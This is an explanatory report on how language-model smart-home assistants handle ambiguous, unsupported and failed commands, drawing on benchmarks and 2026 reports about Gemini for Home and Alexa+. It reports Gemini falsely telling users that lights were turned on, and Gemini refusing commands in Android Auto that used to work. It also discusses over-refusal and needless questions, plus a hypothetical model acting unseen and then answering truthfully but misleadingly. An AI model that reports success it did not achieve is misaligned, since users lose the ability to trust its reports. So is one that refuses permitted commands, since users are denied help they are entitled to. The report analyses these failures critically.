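One study compared DS-IA with SAGE on SAGE's 50 tasks, using GPT-4o-mini for both. A system passed a clear task if it completed the task without asking an unnecessary question, and passed an ambiguous task if it stopped to ask.

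| Tasks | SAGE | DS-IA |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 42.9% | 71.4% |
| Ambiguous | 75.0% | 75.0% |

DS-IA did much better than the other system on clear tasks and asked just as often when a question was needed. The percentages fit a split of 42 clear tasks and 8 ambiguous ones. If that is right, both systems handled six of the ambiguous tasks correctly, but eight tasks are too few to show that they are equally good at asking.

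Jin and colleagues attribute SAGE's failures on clear tasks to excessive questions, but they also report that it produced badly formatted output on simple commands, so some of the failures probably had other causes. SAGE did much better in the original test by Rivkin and colleagues, which used GPT-4 and had no human to ask, so the smaller model and the option to ask may both have hurt it in Jin and colleagues' test. SAGE's agent loop isn't necessarily bad for ambiguous requests, since almost every model in *SMH-Bench* handled those better in a loop.

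Not every ambiguous request deserves a question. Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025), in *AmbiK*, wrote 1,000 pairs of instructions for a kitchen robot, one clear and one ambiguous, and sorted the ambiguous ones by what the robot needs to know:

| Class | Share | Example of what is unclear | Should the robot ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 42% | Whether to use the glass mug or the ceramic one | Always |
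| Common sense | 42.5% | Which appliance to toast bread in | Rarely |
| Safety | 15.5% | Which plate can go in the microwave | Rarely, but an obvious question is more acceptable |

The classes also apply to a home assistant. If two lights are on, the right response to "turn off the light" depends on the user's preference, while "secure the front door" takes only common sense to interpret. Ivanova and colleagues reason that people expect an assistant to know what everybody knows, so they don't want to be asked whether to wash the vegetables for a salad.

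By this reasoning, a robot that is only 90% sure that a plate is safe in the microwave should ask. Their scoring is stricter and counts every question in the safety class as a mistake.

Researchers tested five methods for deciding when to ask a clarifying question, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models. Most combinations of method and model either never produced a question or produced them about equally often for ambiguous and clear instructions. For example, when the models had to label their own answers "certain" or "uncertain", none of the answers led to a question. These models are old, so the results are weak evidence of how well current ones judge ambiguity.

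### Asking with a statistical guarantee

Three of the five methods use *conformal prediction*, a statistical technique that sets the threshold for asking from examples with known answers. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced it to robots that plan with language models. Their system, KnowNo, can be adapted to a home as follows:

1. The developer collects 400 requests and records what each user wanted.
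2. For each request, the language model proposes up to four actions. Software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability.
3. The developer chooses a success rate, such as 85%, and lists the probabilities that the model gave to the 400 correct options, from highest to lowest. The 341st becomes the threshold, because about 85% of the correct options scored at least that high.
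4. For a new request, the system keeps every option that reaches the threshold. If only one remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks the user to choose.

Suppose the threshold is 0.18. For "turn off the light", the model gives the living-room light a score of 0.50 and the balcony light 0.45. Both are above the threshold, so the system asks which one to turn off. For "dim the living room light", the correct call scores 0.93 and no other call reaches 0.18, so the system acts.

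In general, with N examples and an accepted failure rate of ε, the threshold is the probability at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ in the list, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If new requests come from the same source as the examples, the options that remain will include the right one at least 1 − ε of the time on average. This is true even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, but a worse model has to ask more often. (KnowNo uses a slightly stricter version, so that the guarantee very probably holds for the particular examples collected.)

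Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot in an office kitchen, with instructions such as putting "the bowl" in the microwave when there was a metal bowl and a plastic one. With a target success rate of 85%, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time, compared with 62% when it never asked for help, but it asked for help with 67% of the instructions. In another test, a robot arm sorted toy food in several steps and asked for help at least once in 92% of trials.

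Because the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous tasks, a home assistant would ask less often in ordinary use. Still, these rates are far higher than people are used to. Ivanova and colleagues cite research in which clarifications made up about 4% of spontaneous conversation and 11% of exchanges in which one person instructs another.

*CoFineLLM* (2025) tries to reduce the number of questions by fine-tuning the model so that fewer options reach the threshold, while keeping the guarantee. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) presents KnowNo as a good approach when software cannot verify an action. Choosing between two lights is such a case.

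The guarantee holds on average but not necessarily for every subgroup, as *From Debate to Decision* (2026) stresses in applying the same technique to debates between models. If 95% of requests are for lights and 5% for locks, a system could be right on 97% of light requests and only 57% of lock requests and still reach 95% overall. A developer could set a separate threshold for locks, but a 99.7% guarantee would take at least 333 lock requests with known answers.

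The guarantee can also fail when new requests differ from the examples, such as when the family has bought new devices or a guest is speaking. Ren and colleagues note that it assumes a complete description of the surroundings, actions that work, and a person who answers correctly. A resident who has answered the same question many times may stop listening to it.

KnowNo can do badly on harder tasks. When Ivanova and colleagues tested it with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, it never asked about any of their kitchen instructions, and its chosen actions contained only a small share of the expected keywords. A method calibrated for 80% success that never asks should be right about 80% of the time, so either its assumptions did not hold or this implementation was faulty. On Ren and colleagues' own data, Ivanova and colleagues got results close to the original ones.

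### A wrong light or another question?

People who build these systems disagree about how cautious the systems should be. Masood and colleagues worry about an oven left running or a front door unlocked at night, and they consider refusal an ability that language models lack. Jin and colleagues accept somewhat worse performance on simple commands in return for fewer unwanted actions. People who rated Sasha's plans disliked irrelevant actions most, which offers some support for caution.

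However, Rivkin and colleagues had to stop SAGE from asking too much, and Jin and colleagues themselves warn that frequent questions make a smart home less convenient. Answering a question before a lamp comes on may be no easier than using the switch. If the system turns on the wrong light, the user can also see the mistake and easily correct it by saying "no, the other one".

If a wrong light and a false refusal each carry a penalty of 1, asking is worthwhile only if the penalty for a question is below 0.5. Anyone who finds a question more than half as annoying as a wrong light should therefore never get one about lights. For the front door, asking can be the best choice even if the penalty for a question is 0.9. An assistant can therefore act freely on lights and still ask before it unlocks a door, as long as it uses different thresholds for them.

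The penalties in these examples are invented, and none of these researchers measured how residents weigh a wrong action against a question or a refusal. A developer could estimate the penalties for lights from how often people reverse a command, ignore a question or repeat a refused request. Serious mistakes with locks and ovens should be too rare to learn from in this way, so someone has to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable.

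## What should the user be told when a command fails?

When a command fails, the user should hear that it failed and why, because the reason determines what to do next. Checking the plug might fix a lamp that is offline, but it won't help if the lamp can't change colour. The device often reports the right reason, but the reason can get lost before the assistant speaks.

### How the reason gets lost

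Suppose somebody asks for a blue living-room light, but the lamp only has white light. The lamp uses Matter to talk to its maker's hub, and the maker's cloud service connects the hub to Google Home. If the command reaches the lamp, the error takes this route back:

1. The lamp returns a status code. Matter.js, a software implementation of the standard, lists 35 of them. The one that fits is `UnsupportedCluster`, because the lamp lacks the cluster for colour.
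2. The maker's service translates this into one of Google's error codes, `functionNotSupported`.
3. The assistant turns the code into a sentence. Google's *Errors and exceptions* gives a fixed sentence for each code, but an assistant built on a language model could write its own.
4. The user hears that the living-room light doesn't support that function.

A small mistake in step 2 can mislead the user. If the service misspells the code or formats the response incorrectly, the assistant falls back on a generic message, such as "Sorry, device is not available right now". Google uses almost the same sentence for an offline device, so the user may start checking the Wi-Fi for a lamp that works.

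Alexa loses detail in another way. According to Amazon's *Alexa.ErrorResponse Interface 3*, a device maker's service sends an error type and a written message, but Alexa shares only the type with the customer. The message is for the developer's logs. A service that can't find a suitable type can send `INTERNAL_ERROR`, which doesn't identify the cause. Amazon asks developers to use a more specific type where they can, so that Alexa can give the customer better guidance.

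Google also keeps the details on the developer's side, and its *Troubleshooting integration errors* directs developers to error logs for the full description of a failure. In a Google tutorial, when the developer asks the assistant to pause or resume a washer, it says it "couldn't reach" the project. The tutorial mentions no such problem with starting or stopping the washer, so without that message a user would have little reason to suspect the connection. The developer has to look for the real cause on a dashboard that the user never sees.

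Home Assistant users may never learn why a command failed. According to Home Assistant's *Firing intents*, a failed command raises an error, and the developer's own code has to pass the result on to the user.

### What the platforms can report

The table compares the codes for four common problems.

| Problem | Matter | Alexa | Google Home | Home Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing device | None for a device that is absent altogether; `UnsupportedEndpoint` for a missing part of one | `NO_SUCH_ENDPOINT` | `deviceNotFound` | `no_valid_targets` |
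| Unsupported command or attribute | `UnsupportedCommand`, `UnsupportedAttribute`, `UnsupportedCluster` | `INVALID_DIRECTIVE` | `functionNotSupported` | No specific code |
| Value out of range | `ConstraintError` | `VALUE_OUT_OF_RANGE`, or a separate code for temperatures | `percentOutOfRange`, or `valueOutOfRange` for temperatures | No specific code |
| Unreachable device | No specific code; `Timeout` is the closest | `ENDPOINT_UNREACHABLE`, or `BRIDGE_UNREACHABLE` for a hub | `deviceOffline` | No specific code |

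Matter has gaps in the first and last rows because its status codes normally come from the device, and a device that is missing or unplugged can't send one. The hub has to infer the problem from the missing reply. According to SmartThings' *Interaction Model*, the SmartThings hub guarantees a response to every read, write or command, possibly with an error status. The program that handles the device therefore doesn't wait forever.

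Alexa's `INVALID_DIRECTIVE` error covers both malformed commands and commands that the device maker's service doesn't support. The customer therefore can't tell from the error type whether the software has a bug or the product doesn't support the command.

Home Assistant's *Conversation API* lists only four error codes: `no_valid_targets`, one for a sentence the software didn't understand, one for an unexpected error during handling, and one for everything else. A lamp that can't change colour could therefore produce the same code as a lamp that has no power. The response also has a field for the spoken reply, which can contain any explanation, but other software can't rely on free text as it can on a code.

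Even a correct error code may leave out what the user needs. When a requested temperature is out of range, Google's assistant tells the user that the device can't be set to it, but not which temperatures would work. Alexa lets the device maker's service include the valid range with the error. An assistant that has the range could reply, "The thermostat only goes up to 30 degrees. Should I set it to 30?" On another platform, an assistant could get that limit from the home registry.

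### Why "unsupported" and "offline" need different replies

An offline device may work again in a minute, so the reply can suggest checking its power or trying again later. An unsupported request will fail every time until somebody changes the home or its registry. In that case, the reply should say what is missing and, if possible, offer something the home can do. For the blue light, the reply could be "The living-room light doesn't do colours, but I can dim it."

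Google's error messages make this distinction hard to hear. For `deviceNotFound`, the assistant says that the device "isn't available" and suggests setting it up again. For `deviceOffline`, it says that the device "isn't available right now". A user who follows the set-up advice when a lamp is only unplugged will repeat the whole process unnecessarily.

A missing device can also mean that the registry is out of date. Google advises developers who see `deviceNotFound` to check that Google's list of the home's devices matches their own, and to request an update whenever a device is added or removed. So the assistant shouldn't tell the owner of a new lamp that the lamp doesn't exist. It could say, "I can't find a reading lamp in the bedroom. If it's new, try refreshing the device list," which is accurate whether there is no such lamp or the registry is out of date.

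Other failures need a third kind of reply, because the device is present and working but its current state prevents it from carrying out the command. The most useful replies in Google's list are for these cases, because they give both the problem and the fix. If a dishwasher door is open, the assistant asks the user to close it and try again. If a thermostat is in eco mode, the assistant explains that the user has to switch modes before changing the temperature.

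### From an error marker to an explanation

HomeBench's `error_input` marker is enough for scoring, but it is useless as a reply because it gives no reason. DS-IA could give one because it looks up the room, device and method separately. In Jin and colleagues' worked example, its reply to the user is "Failed: Kitchen dehumidifier not found."

But their printed algorithm wouldn't produce that sentence, because when a lookup fails, it stores the device's name but not which of the three lookups failed. If the user asked for a blue living-room light along with a valid command, they would hear only that the light had failed, just as if there were no light. If the first stage rejects the whole request, the user hears "No valid device", without a device name. Storing the failed lookup with the device name would fix the first problem with almost no extra work.

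Jung and colleagues set a higher standard in OmniSmartHome. A language model judges each reply to an infeasible request, and the reply passes only if it meets four conditions:

- It clearly states that the assistant can't or didn't carry out the request.
- It gives the right reason.
- It doesn't claim that the assistant did, scheduled or changed anything towards the request.
- Its factual claims agree with what the tools returned.

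Here is how some invented replies to "turn on the bedroom AC" would do in the home with four devices, which has no bedroom AC:

| Reply | Result |
|---|---|
| "Sorry, I can't do that." | Fails because it gives no reason |
| "The bedroom AC is offline." | Fails because the reason is wrong |
| "There's no bedroom AC, so I set the living-room thermostat to 24." | Fails because it reports an action instead of refusing |
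| "There's no bedroom AC, but there is one on the balcony." | Fails because the balcony has only a light |
| "There's no bedroom AC. Should I change the living-room thermostat?" | Passes |

The last reply passes because the judge allows suggestions and questions. The judge also ignores length, wording and the number of steps the model took.

Each infeasible episode is labelled with one of four reasons: the device or sound the user mentions doesn't exist, nothing in the room can produce the change, the device is already at its limit, or the times contradict each other. In one recorded episode, a boy asks for lower humidity in his room while standing in another room. The assistant has to recognise him, find that no device in his room can lower the humidity, and tell him so, rather than use a device in the room where he is standing.

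These conditions are a good minimum, but a reply can meet them and still be unhelpful. The judge accepts the bare name of the reason type, so "physical limit" would count as an explanation of why a fan can't go faster. The four conditions also apply only to the reply. A model could switch on a heater in the next room without telling the user, then truthfully say that the kitchen has no heater. No condition explicitly rules this out, although the judge sees the model's actions and might still reject the reply. A product should therefore also check that a refused request has changed nothing in the home.

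None of the four reasons covers a device that is offline or jammed, so the test doesn't show how well models explain such failures. The test also ends with the assistant's reply. Jung and colleagues had people attempt the tasks but didn't measure whether residents understood the refusals or knew what to do next.

### When the home can do only part of it

If a user asks the assistant to turn on the kitchen light and an oven that isn't connected, it can turn on the light and say that it couldn't find the oven. DS-IA handles all mixed requests this way, and HomeBench requires it. This is usually right because the commands are unrelated and the user would otherwise have to repeat the one that works.

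The platforms can report such mixed results. On Google Home, the device maker's service returns a separate status for each light, so one offline lamp doesn't turn the whole request into an error. If the hub is offline and none of the lights can respond, the service can return a single error for all of them. Home Assistant returns one list of successes and another of failures, but both lists arrive in a response of type `action_done`. Software that reads only the type could announce that everything worked while a lamp is still off.

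Partial execution is dangerous when the failed command was meant to make another one safe. Suppose a user says, "Turn on the hallway camera and unlock the front door for the courier", but the home has no hallway camera. The unlock command is valid on its own, so a system that checks each call separately would unlock the door for a stranger with nobody watching. Before acting, the assistant should ask, "I can't find a hallway camera. Should I still unlock the door?"

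If the camera doesn't exist, a registry check can find the problem before the assistant sends any command. If the camera exists but is offline, the assistant may discover this only after it has started carrying out the request. It should therefore switch on the camera first, confirm that it is running, and only then unlock the door. If it sends both commands at once, the door may already be unlocked by the time it learns that the camera has failed.

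Alarm systems can already either warn the user about a problem and arm anyway, or wait for the user to decide. On Google Home, the alarm maker's service can report an open window as a problem that doesn't block arming, and the assistant says, "Ok, arming the security system. The front window is open." If the service marks the window as blocking, the command fails. Alexa has an error type for open zones that the user must bypass before arming.

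A simple rule is to ask the user first whenever part of a request fails and another part would unlock a door, disarm an alarm or start an appliance that gets hot. This is simpler than having a language model judge whether the two commands depend on each other, which it could get wrong. The rule will produce some unnecessary questions, but only for requests that are both mixed and risky. HomeBench would mark the question about the courier as a failure, because its answer key requires the supported command to go ahead.

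### How an assistant reports success when nothing happened

The most harmful thing an assistant can say after a command fails is that it worked, because a user who hears "The front door is locked" has no reason to check. This error, false success, can happen in several ways even when the model has understood the request and chosen the right device.

**The assistant writes the reply too early.** In direct generation, a model can write the command and a confirmation in the same output, before the device has received anything. DS-IA's printed algorithm has a similar flaw. Jin and colleagues describe its message as a summary of the execution results, but the algorithm returns "Success." as soon as all the lookups pass, without waiting for a device to respond. If the lamp is in the registry but unplugged, the user still hears that the command worked. An implementation could easily wait for the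 result before replying.

**Software can report success before a command has been carried out.** Nordic Semiconductor's *Matter Interaction Model and interaction types* describes how a controller unlocks a Matter door lock. The controller first sends a timed request, which opens a window of five seconds in the example, and the lock replies `SUCCESS`. The controller then sends the unlock command. The extra exchange prevents an attacker from recording the command and replaying it later. A program that treated the first `SUCCESS` as the result would report the door unlocked before the controller had sent the unlock command.

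Slow devices take longer to finish a command after starting it. In an example from Google's *Handle errors and exceptions*, a user asks to close a garage door and the door jams on the way down, still 70% open. If the developer has implemented follow-up notifications, the maker's service can send one, and the assistant then reports the jam. Otherwise, the last thing the user hears may be that the door is closing.

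**A scheduled command fails later.** As in SimuHome, a confirmation may mean only that the platform has saved the schedule. If the heater is offline at the scheduled time, a notification can alert the user to the failure. Google gives the example of a dryer that stops because someone opened its door mid-cycle. The manufacturer's service can report this without the user having to ask.

The user can hear the wrong reply even when a service returns the right error code. In a developer's report from 2019, copied on the site Lightrun, a service returned a device-offline error, but the Google speaker announced that it was switching the device on or off. Another developer had the same problem and solved it by sending the device's ID as text instead of a number. One of the maintainers couldn't reproduce the fault, and the report is old, so it is weak evidence about Google Home today.

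### Checking the state before saying "done"

Most of these errors have the same remedy. After sending a command, the software reads the state of the device and compares it with the intended result. For "lock the front door", this could work as follows:

1. Code records the intended state, which is locked.
2. It sends the command and waits for the response to that command, ignoring any earlier acknowledgements.
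3. It reads the lock's state. If the bolt may still be moving, it waits briefly and reads again.
4. If the lock reports that it is locked, the assistant says so. If it reports a jam, the assistant says that the door is still unlocked and why.
5. If no answer arrives, the assistant says, "I sent the command, but the lock hasn't confirmed it. Please check the door."

The fifth step matters because, after a timeout, "The door is locked" and "I couldn't lock the door" would both be guesses. Ordinary code can make the comparison and give the language model the result, so the model doesn't have to infer success from a long series of tool responses.

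For a scheduled command, the software has to make the same check after the scheduled time. The SimuHome experiment showed that the result can help the model repair a failed schedule as well as report it.

The extra reading takes time, but the user doesn't always have to wait for it. Somebody in the living room can see whether the lamp has come on, so the assistant can stay silent unless the check fails. For a lock or a garage door, it can say "Locking the front door" at once and confirm when the check is complete. This form is accurate because it describes an action in progress, and Google uses it in its example of a lock with a low battery.

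Where the software reads the state also matters. Google asks device makers to report within five minutes when a device goes offline. Until that report arrives, the platform's stored copy of the state may still show an unplugged lamp as online and lit. Reading from the device itself avoids this problem, but some devices only report the state they were last set to, so a lamp with a broken bulb may well report that it is on.

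A state check also can't detect that the assistant chose the wrong device. After SAGE mixed up the dehumidifiers, a check would have confirmed that the one in the study was at zero. The confirmation should therefore name the device and the room. If the assistant says "The dehumidifier in the study is now at zero" instead of "Done," the user has a chance to notice the mistake.

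## How reliable are the assistants now in people's homes?

Neither Google nor Amazon appears to publish how often its home assistant gets a device command wrong. User reports suggest that Google's new assistant, Gemini for Home, became much faster and somewhat more reliable in autumn 2026. But in September, Gemini was still telling some smartwatch owners that it had turned on their lights when it hadn't.

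Gemini for Home is the language-model replacement for Google Assistant on speakers and displays. Google began introducing it in autumn 2025, and Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* still describes it as early access. Amazon's equivalent, Alexa+, costs $19.99 a month but is free for Amazon Prime members, according to Roepel's *Google Gemini Vs. Alexa Plus* (2026).

### How a command reaches the device

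A language model can't switch on a lamp by itself. Amazon says in its account of the technology behind Alexa+ that such models don't inherently support APIs, the interfaces through which software operates devices and services. Amazon therefore built a separate layer to call APIs. For each type of task, the layer has "experts", Amazon's term for groups of systems, APIs and instructions. Through them, Alexa+ controls products from companies such as Philips Hue and Roborock.

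Amazon's *New developer tools to build LLM-powered experiences with Alexa* (2023) describes an earlier version of the plan in more detail. Developers supply API specifications and descriptions in ordinary language. Alexa then picks a provider and works out the API calls from the user's situation, the device and the conversation so far. If Alexa+ still works this way, the language model interprets the request and the device maker's interface limits what the command can do. These descriptions don't make clear whether a simple command such as "turn on the light" bypasses the language model.

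The release notes *What's new in Google Home* (Google, 2026) describe Gemini for Home mostly by how it handles particular phrases. Some phrases seem to follow fixed rules. "I'm home" starts a saved routine, and "turn off the kitchen" affects only the lights. "Turn on the lights" includes a device named Table Glow because the manufacturer's data identify it as a lamp. Using these data is a sensible way to handle the kind of careless device names that misled the models in Sasha. Other phrases need general knowledge, which language models are good at. Since March, for example, users have been able to ask for "the color of the ocean" without naming a colour.

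Google has also used limits that apply even when the model misinterprets a request. The software developer Willison (2024) quotes Google's instructions from when it connected the Gemini phone app to smart homes. The app couldn't perform some actions on locks, gates and garage doors, and gave users a link to the Google Home app instead. Google also told users not to rely on Gemini where a command that failed to start or stop could cause injury. These instructions are two years old and concern the phone app, so Gemini for Home may allow more.

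The open-source platform Home Assistant has a built-in voice assistant that compares a sentence with templates and with the names of devices the user made available to it. Users can also connect a language model and turn on a setting that tries the templates first and sends the model only the requests they don't match. Without a language model, the assistant responds to those requests by saying it didn't understand.

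A request for a missing device can't match any device's name, so it goes to the language model along with the vague and unusual requests. This should make the model's refusals more trustworthy. The household from earlier makes 20 unsupported requests in every 1,000. If the templates handle 900 of the supported ones, the model receives only the remaining 100. Suppose it refuses 88% of the unsupported requests, as before, and wrongly refuses 10% of the other 80. The earlier example assumed 3%, but the rate should be higher here because the easy requests are gone.

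- right refusals: 20 × 0.88 ≈ 18
- wrong refusals: 80 × 0.10 = 8

When the model handled all 1,000 requests, it wrongly refused 29 and correctly refused the same 18. The 900 and the 10% are guesses, but any set of templates that handles most simple commands would reduce wrong refusals relative to correct ones.

### The watch and the car

Android Authority's *Wear OS users can't get Gemini to control their smart home* (2026) reports that dozens of people with smartwatches running Google's Wear OS complained about Gemini on Reddit in early September 2026. When they asked the watch to operate a device, Gemini told them that it had carried out the command, but nothing happened. The person who started the discussion had this problem with lights, air conditioning and a vacuum cleaner. Most complaints came from owners of Google's Pixel Watch, and some from owners of Galaxy and OnePlus watches.

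Gemini could still control devices from a phone or a speaker, and the Google Home app worked on the watch. The devices and the platform were probably fine, so the fault was most likely in their connection to Gemini on the watch. Whatever the cause, the state check described earlier could have kept Gemini from reporting success.

Google said it had fixed the problem. But Horne (2026) reported in *Gemini’s rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto* that by September 18 some users of Android Auto, Google's software for car screens, had a different one. When one driver asked Gemini to control the air conditioning at home, it replied that it "cannot control smart home devices through Google Maps while driving", although the driver had been giving it such commands for months. Another user found that the commands still worked in the Gemini app. Horne could not tell whether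 Google had broken something or restricted the feature on purpose.

The fault on the watch was more serious because someone who is told that the heater is off may leave the house with it running. A driver who gets a refusal knows that the air conditioning is still off and can use another app.

### What Google fixed in 2026

Google updates Gemini for Home every couple of weeks, and its fixes show what was going wrong. The table's March and April entries come from Google's release notes. The later ones come from Oberoi (2026), *Gemini for Home just fixed one of its strangest limitations*; Schenck (2026), *Google is cleaning up Home’s messiest bugs*; Keverenge (2026), *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands*; and Kellen (2026), *Google Home and Gemini Get 19+ Changes in Fresh Update*.

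| Date of fix | What went wrong before | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| March 2 | "Turn off the kitchen" could affect more than the lights | Extra commands |
| April 28 | Gemini confused new commands with follow-ups and asked needless questions | Unnecessary question |
| September 2 | "Stop the music and turn off the living room lights" led to a confused reply or an error | Failure on a supported request with several commands |
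| October 29 | Speakers said "sorry, I didn't understand" when nobody had asked for anything | Reply to a request that nobody made |
| November 12 | Gemini guessed when several devices matched a request | Acting on an ambiguous request |
| November 12 | In rare cases, Gemini did not set a sleep timer that the user had asked for | Missing command, possibly with false success |
| November 25 | After turning off the living-room lights, Gemini could lose track of what "turn them back on" referred to | Lost context |

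Most of these failures resemble ones that researchers found in simulated homes, so the benchmarks seem to test the right things even if their rates don't apply to products.

Some of the fixes have opposite effects. In April, Google made Gemini ask fewer questions. In November, it let Gemini ask which device the user meant and reduced what Keverenge calls "unhelpful refusals". Changing how often Gemini acts, asks or refuses can replace one kind of error with another. If Gemini refuses less often, for example, it may carry out more requests that it should have refused. Determining whether Gemini now makes fewer mistakes overall would require error rates from before and after each update.

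A fault may also persist in some homes after the release notes list it as fixed. Updates reach users gradually, and Google warns that the notes, which it writes with Gemini's help, may need corrections. TechRadar's *A new Gemini for Home update is rolling out* reports that when Google announced on August 20 better recognition of Spotify requests and fixes to light controls, users complained that older faults remained.

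### Speed

Google's figures for device commands measure speed. In March, it announced that responses to everyday commands such as "turn on the lights" would be up to 40% faster. In April, it announced a further gain of up to 1.5 seconds for lights and plugs. Both figures are best cases, and Google gives no starting point for either. The April figure implies that some light and plug commands had been taking more than 1.5 seconds, which is a noticeable delay.

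At the end of September, Google announced faster responses and better hearing in noisy rooms (Oberoi, 2026, *Gemini for Home is now better at hearing you in noisy rooms*). Two weeks later, it made local control of Matter devices, including Philips Hue lights, faster through its home hubs (Oberoi, 2026, *Gemini for Home is finally learning that 'stop' means stop*). By November 25, Google had finished rolling out what it called substantial performance improvements for most common commands.

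Users noticed that Gemini for Home had become faster. Steele (2026), in *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users*, quotes a person who had switched to Gemini in 2025 and found that the devices had "gone back from unusable to usable". One of Steele's colleagues found that timers and lights had suddenly become quick. These are only impressions, but people are good at noticing a delay, and the reports came within days of an update that one user described as entirely about speed. Of the improvements Google announced in 2026, the increase in speed has the best support.

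### Why complaints give no failure rate

A complaint shows that something failed in someone's home. Calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how many commands worked, and satisfied users rarely report those.

If a household gave 20 commands a day and 1% of them failed, it would see about six failures a month, which is enough to annoy people. A million such households would see 200,000 failures a day. Forums could therefore fill with complaints whether an assistant was right 99% of the time or only 90%.

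The only failure rate in circulation comes from one reviewer. SlashGear's *Can Gemini Make Google Home Less Awful?* reports that nothing happens "around a quarter of the time" when the reviewer asks Gemini to turn on the lights. Gemini often says that it worked, and when challenged it sometimes says that the lights aren't smart lights. This is good evidence that false reports of success aren't limited to watches, but the figure is nearly useless as a failure rate. Even if the reviewer had carefully counted 40 commands, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way, and the result would apply only to one home.

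Other reports from single homes contradict it. One user in Steele's article has four Google speakers and about 20 connected devices, all of which work well. TechRadar's *Should you upgrade to Gemini for Home?* describes a user whose display could no longer set alarms or control lights, and others in the same discussion who had no such trouble. Grush (2026), in *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home*, found on December 3 that most devices had carried over without problems, although one cheap smart plug had stopped working. Grush describes early problems and a dramatic improvement after the late November updates. These homes could have had different results because of their devices, their networks or the dates of the reports.

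Reader polls don't help much either. Horne's article includes a poll of 598 readers, in which 29% called Gemini in Android Auto "too chatty and unreliable" and 5% loved it. Readers chose whether to vote, and the question covered everything Gemini does in a car.

The available figure for Alexa+ measures use. Amazon (2026) reports that customers engage with Alexa two to three times more than before, on a broader range of topics. They could trust it more, but depending on what Amazon counts as engagement, the increase could also include commands repeated because the first attempt failed. Roepel mentions users who found that Alexa+ may struggle on older devices, but gives no numbers. This evidence is not enough to rank Alexa+ and Gemini. Many faults in Gemini are known, perhaps partly because Google often publishes its fixes and technology sites follow them closely.

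The test by Kasnesis and colleagues described earlier comes closest to an independent measurement. In it, Claude Sonnet 5 got 99.1% of device-control requests right with real Home Assistant device lists. Home Assistant contributors have also built test sets with simulated homes to compare language models. Such tests measure how well a model picks the command, so they would have missed the fault on the watches, where Gemini probably understood the request.

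Google and Amazon could measure much of this themselves. Google already gives device makers a page, Google Home Vitals, for monitoring connection errors in their own products. A comparable figure for the assistant would be the share of commands that left the device in the state the user asked for. The company would need people to check a sample of requests, because a log wouldn't show that the assistant had dimmed the wrong lamp. The most valuable addition would be how often the assistant reported success when the device had not changed.

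### Were the old assistants better?

In *Gemini for Home*, Google justifies replacing its old assistant by saying that people had to speak to their homes in "rigid, specific commands". SlashGear's reviewer, though otherwise very critical, was amazed at no longer having to memorise phrases to adjust a thermostat. In research, language models could also interpret complaints and vague goals that would be hard to cover with templates.

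The other advantage is that users can combine several commands in one sentence. Google promoted this ability when it upgraded Gemini for Home to Gemini 3.1 in May, but the assistant could not handle a music command and a device command in the same sentence until September, almost a year after its introduction. Longer requests also give the assistant more chances to make a mistake, as the mixed requests in HomeBench showed.

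Language models add less on simple commands, because a template assistant already understands "turn on the kitchen lights" and should interpret the same words the same way each time. Repeated runs by Zhang and colleagues showed that a language model may interpret them differently from one run to the next. There is strong evidence that Gemini was slow, since Google spent much of the year making it faster, but the evidence that it is less predictable than Google Assistant is mostly anecdotal.

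The old assistant also failed at times. Android Authority's *'Ok Google, turn on the lights' is mysteriously broken for many users* (2025) reported that in July 2025 many users could no longer turn on groups of lights by voice with Google Assistant. Google acknowledged the fault, and many users could still control their lights in the Google Home app, according to Android Authority's *Google says it's working to fix voice commands for your smart lights* (2025). The same was true of the watches a year later. In both cases something apparently broke between the assistant and the lights, and interpreting sentences differently would probably not have prevented it.

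A comparison with Google Assistant as it is today would also be unfair to the older design. Google removed features from Assistant in 2024 and 2025, as Steele reports. Some users suspect that Google made it worse on purpose so that they would switch, but that is speculation. Grush has two third-party displays that still run Assistant. One, a JBL Link View, controls the home well enough but fails to understand searches more often than it used to.

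For a household that mostly switches lights on and off, templates with a language model as a fallback seem like the better design. The templates would handle the usual commands quickly and consistently, and the model would handle requests like "make it cozy in here". This judgement is based on how the two methods work, since nobody has compared them on the same commands in ordinary homes.

Google will end Assistant on all its home devices on August 2, 2027, and a home that has switched to Gemini can't switch back (Schenck, 2026, *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*). Grush recommends that people with Google's own speakers switch now, but that Sonos owners wait, because some commands can stop working completely on Sonos speakers once the household has moved to Gemini.
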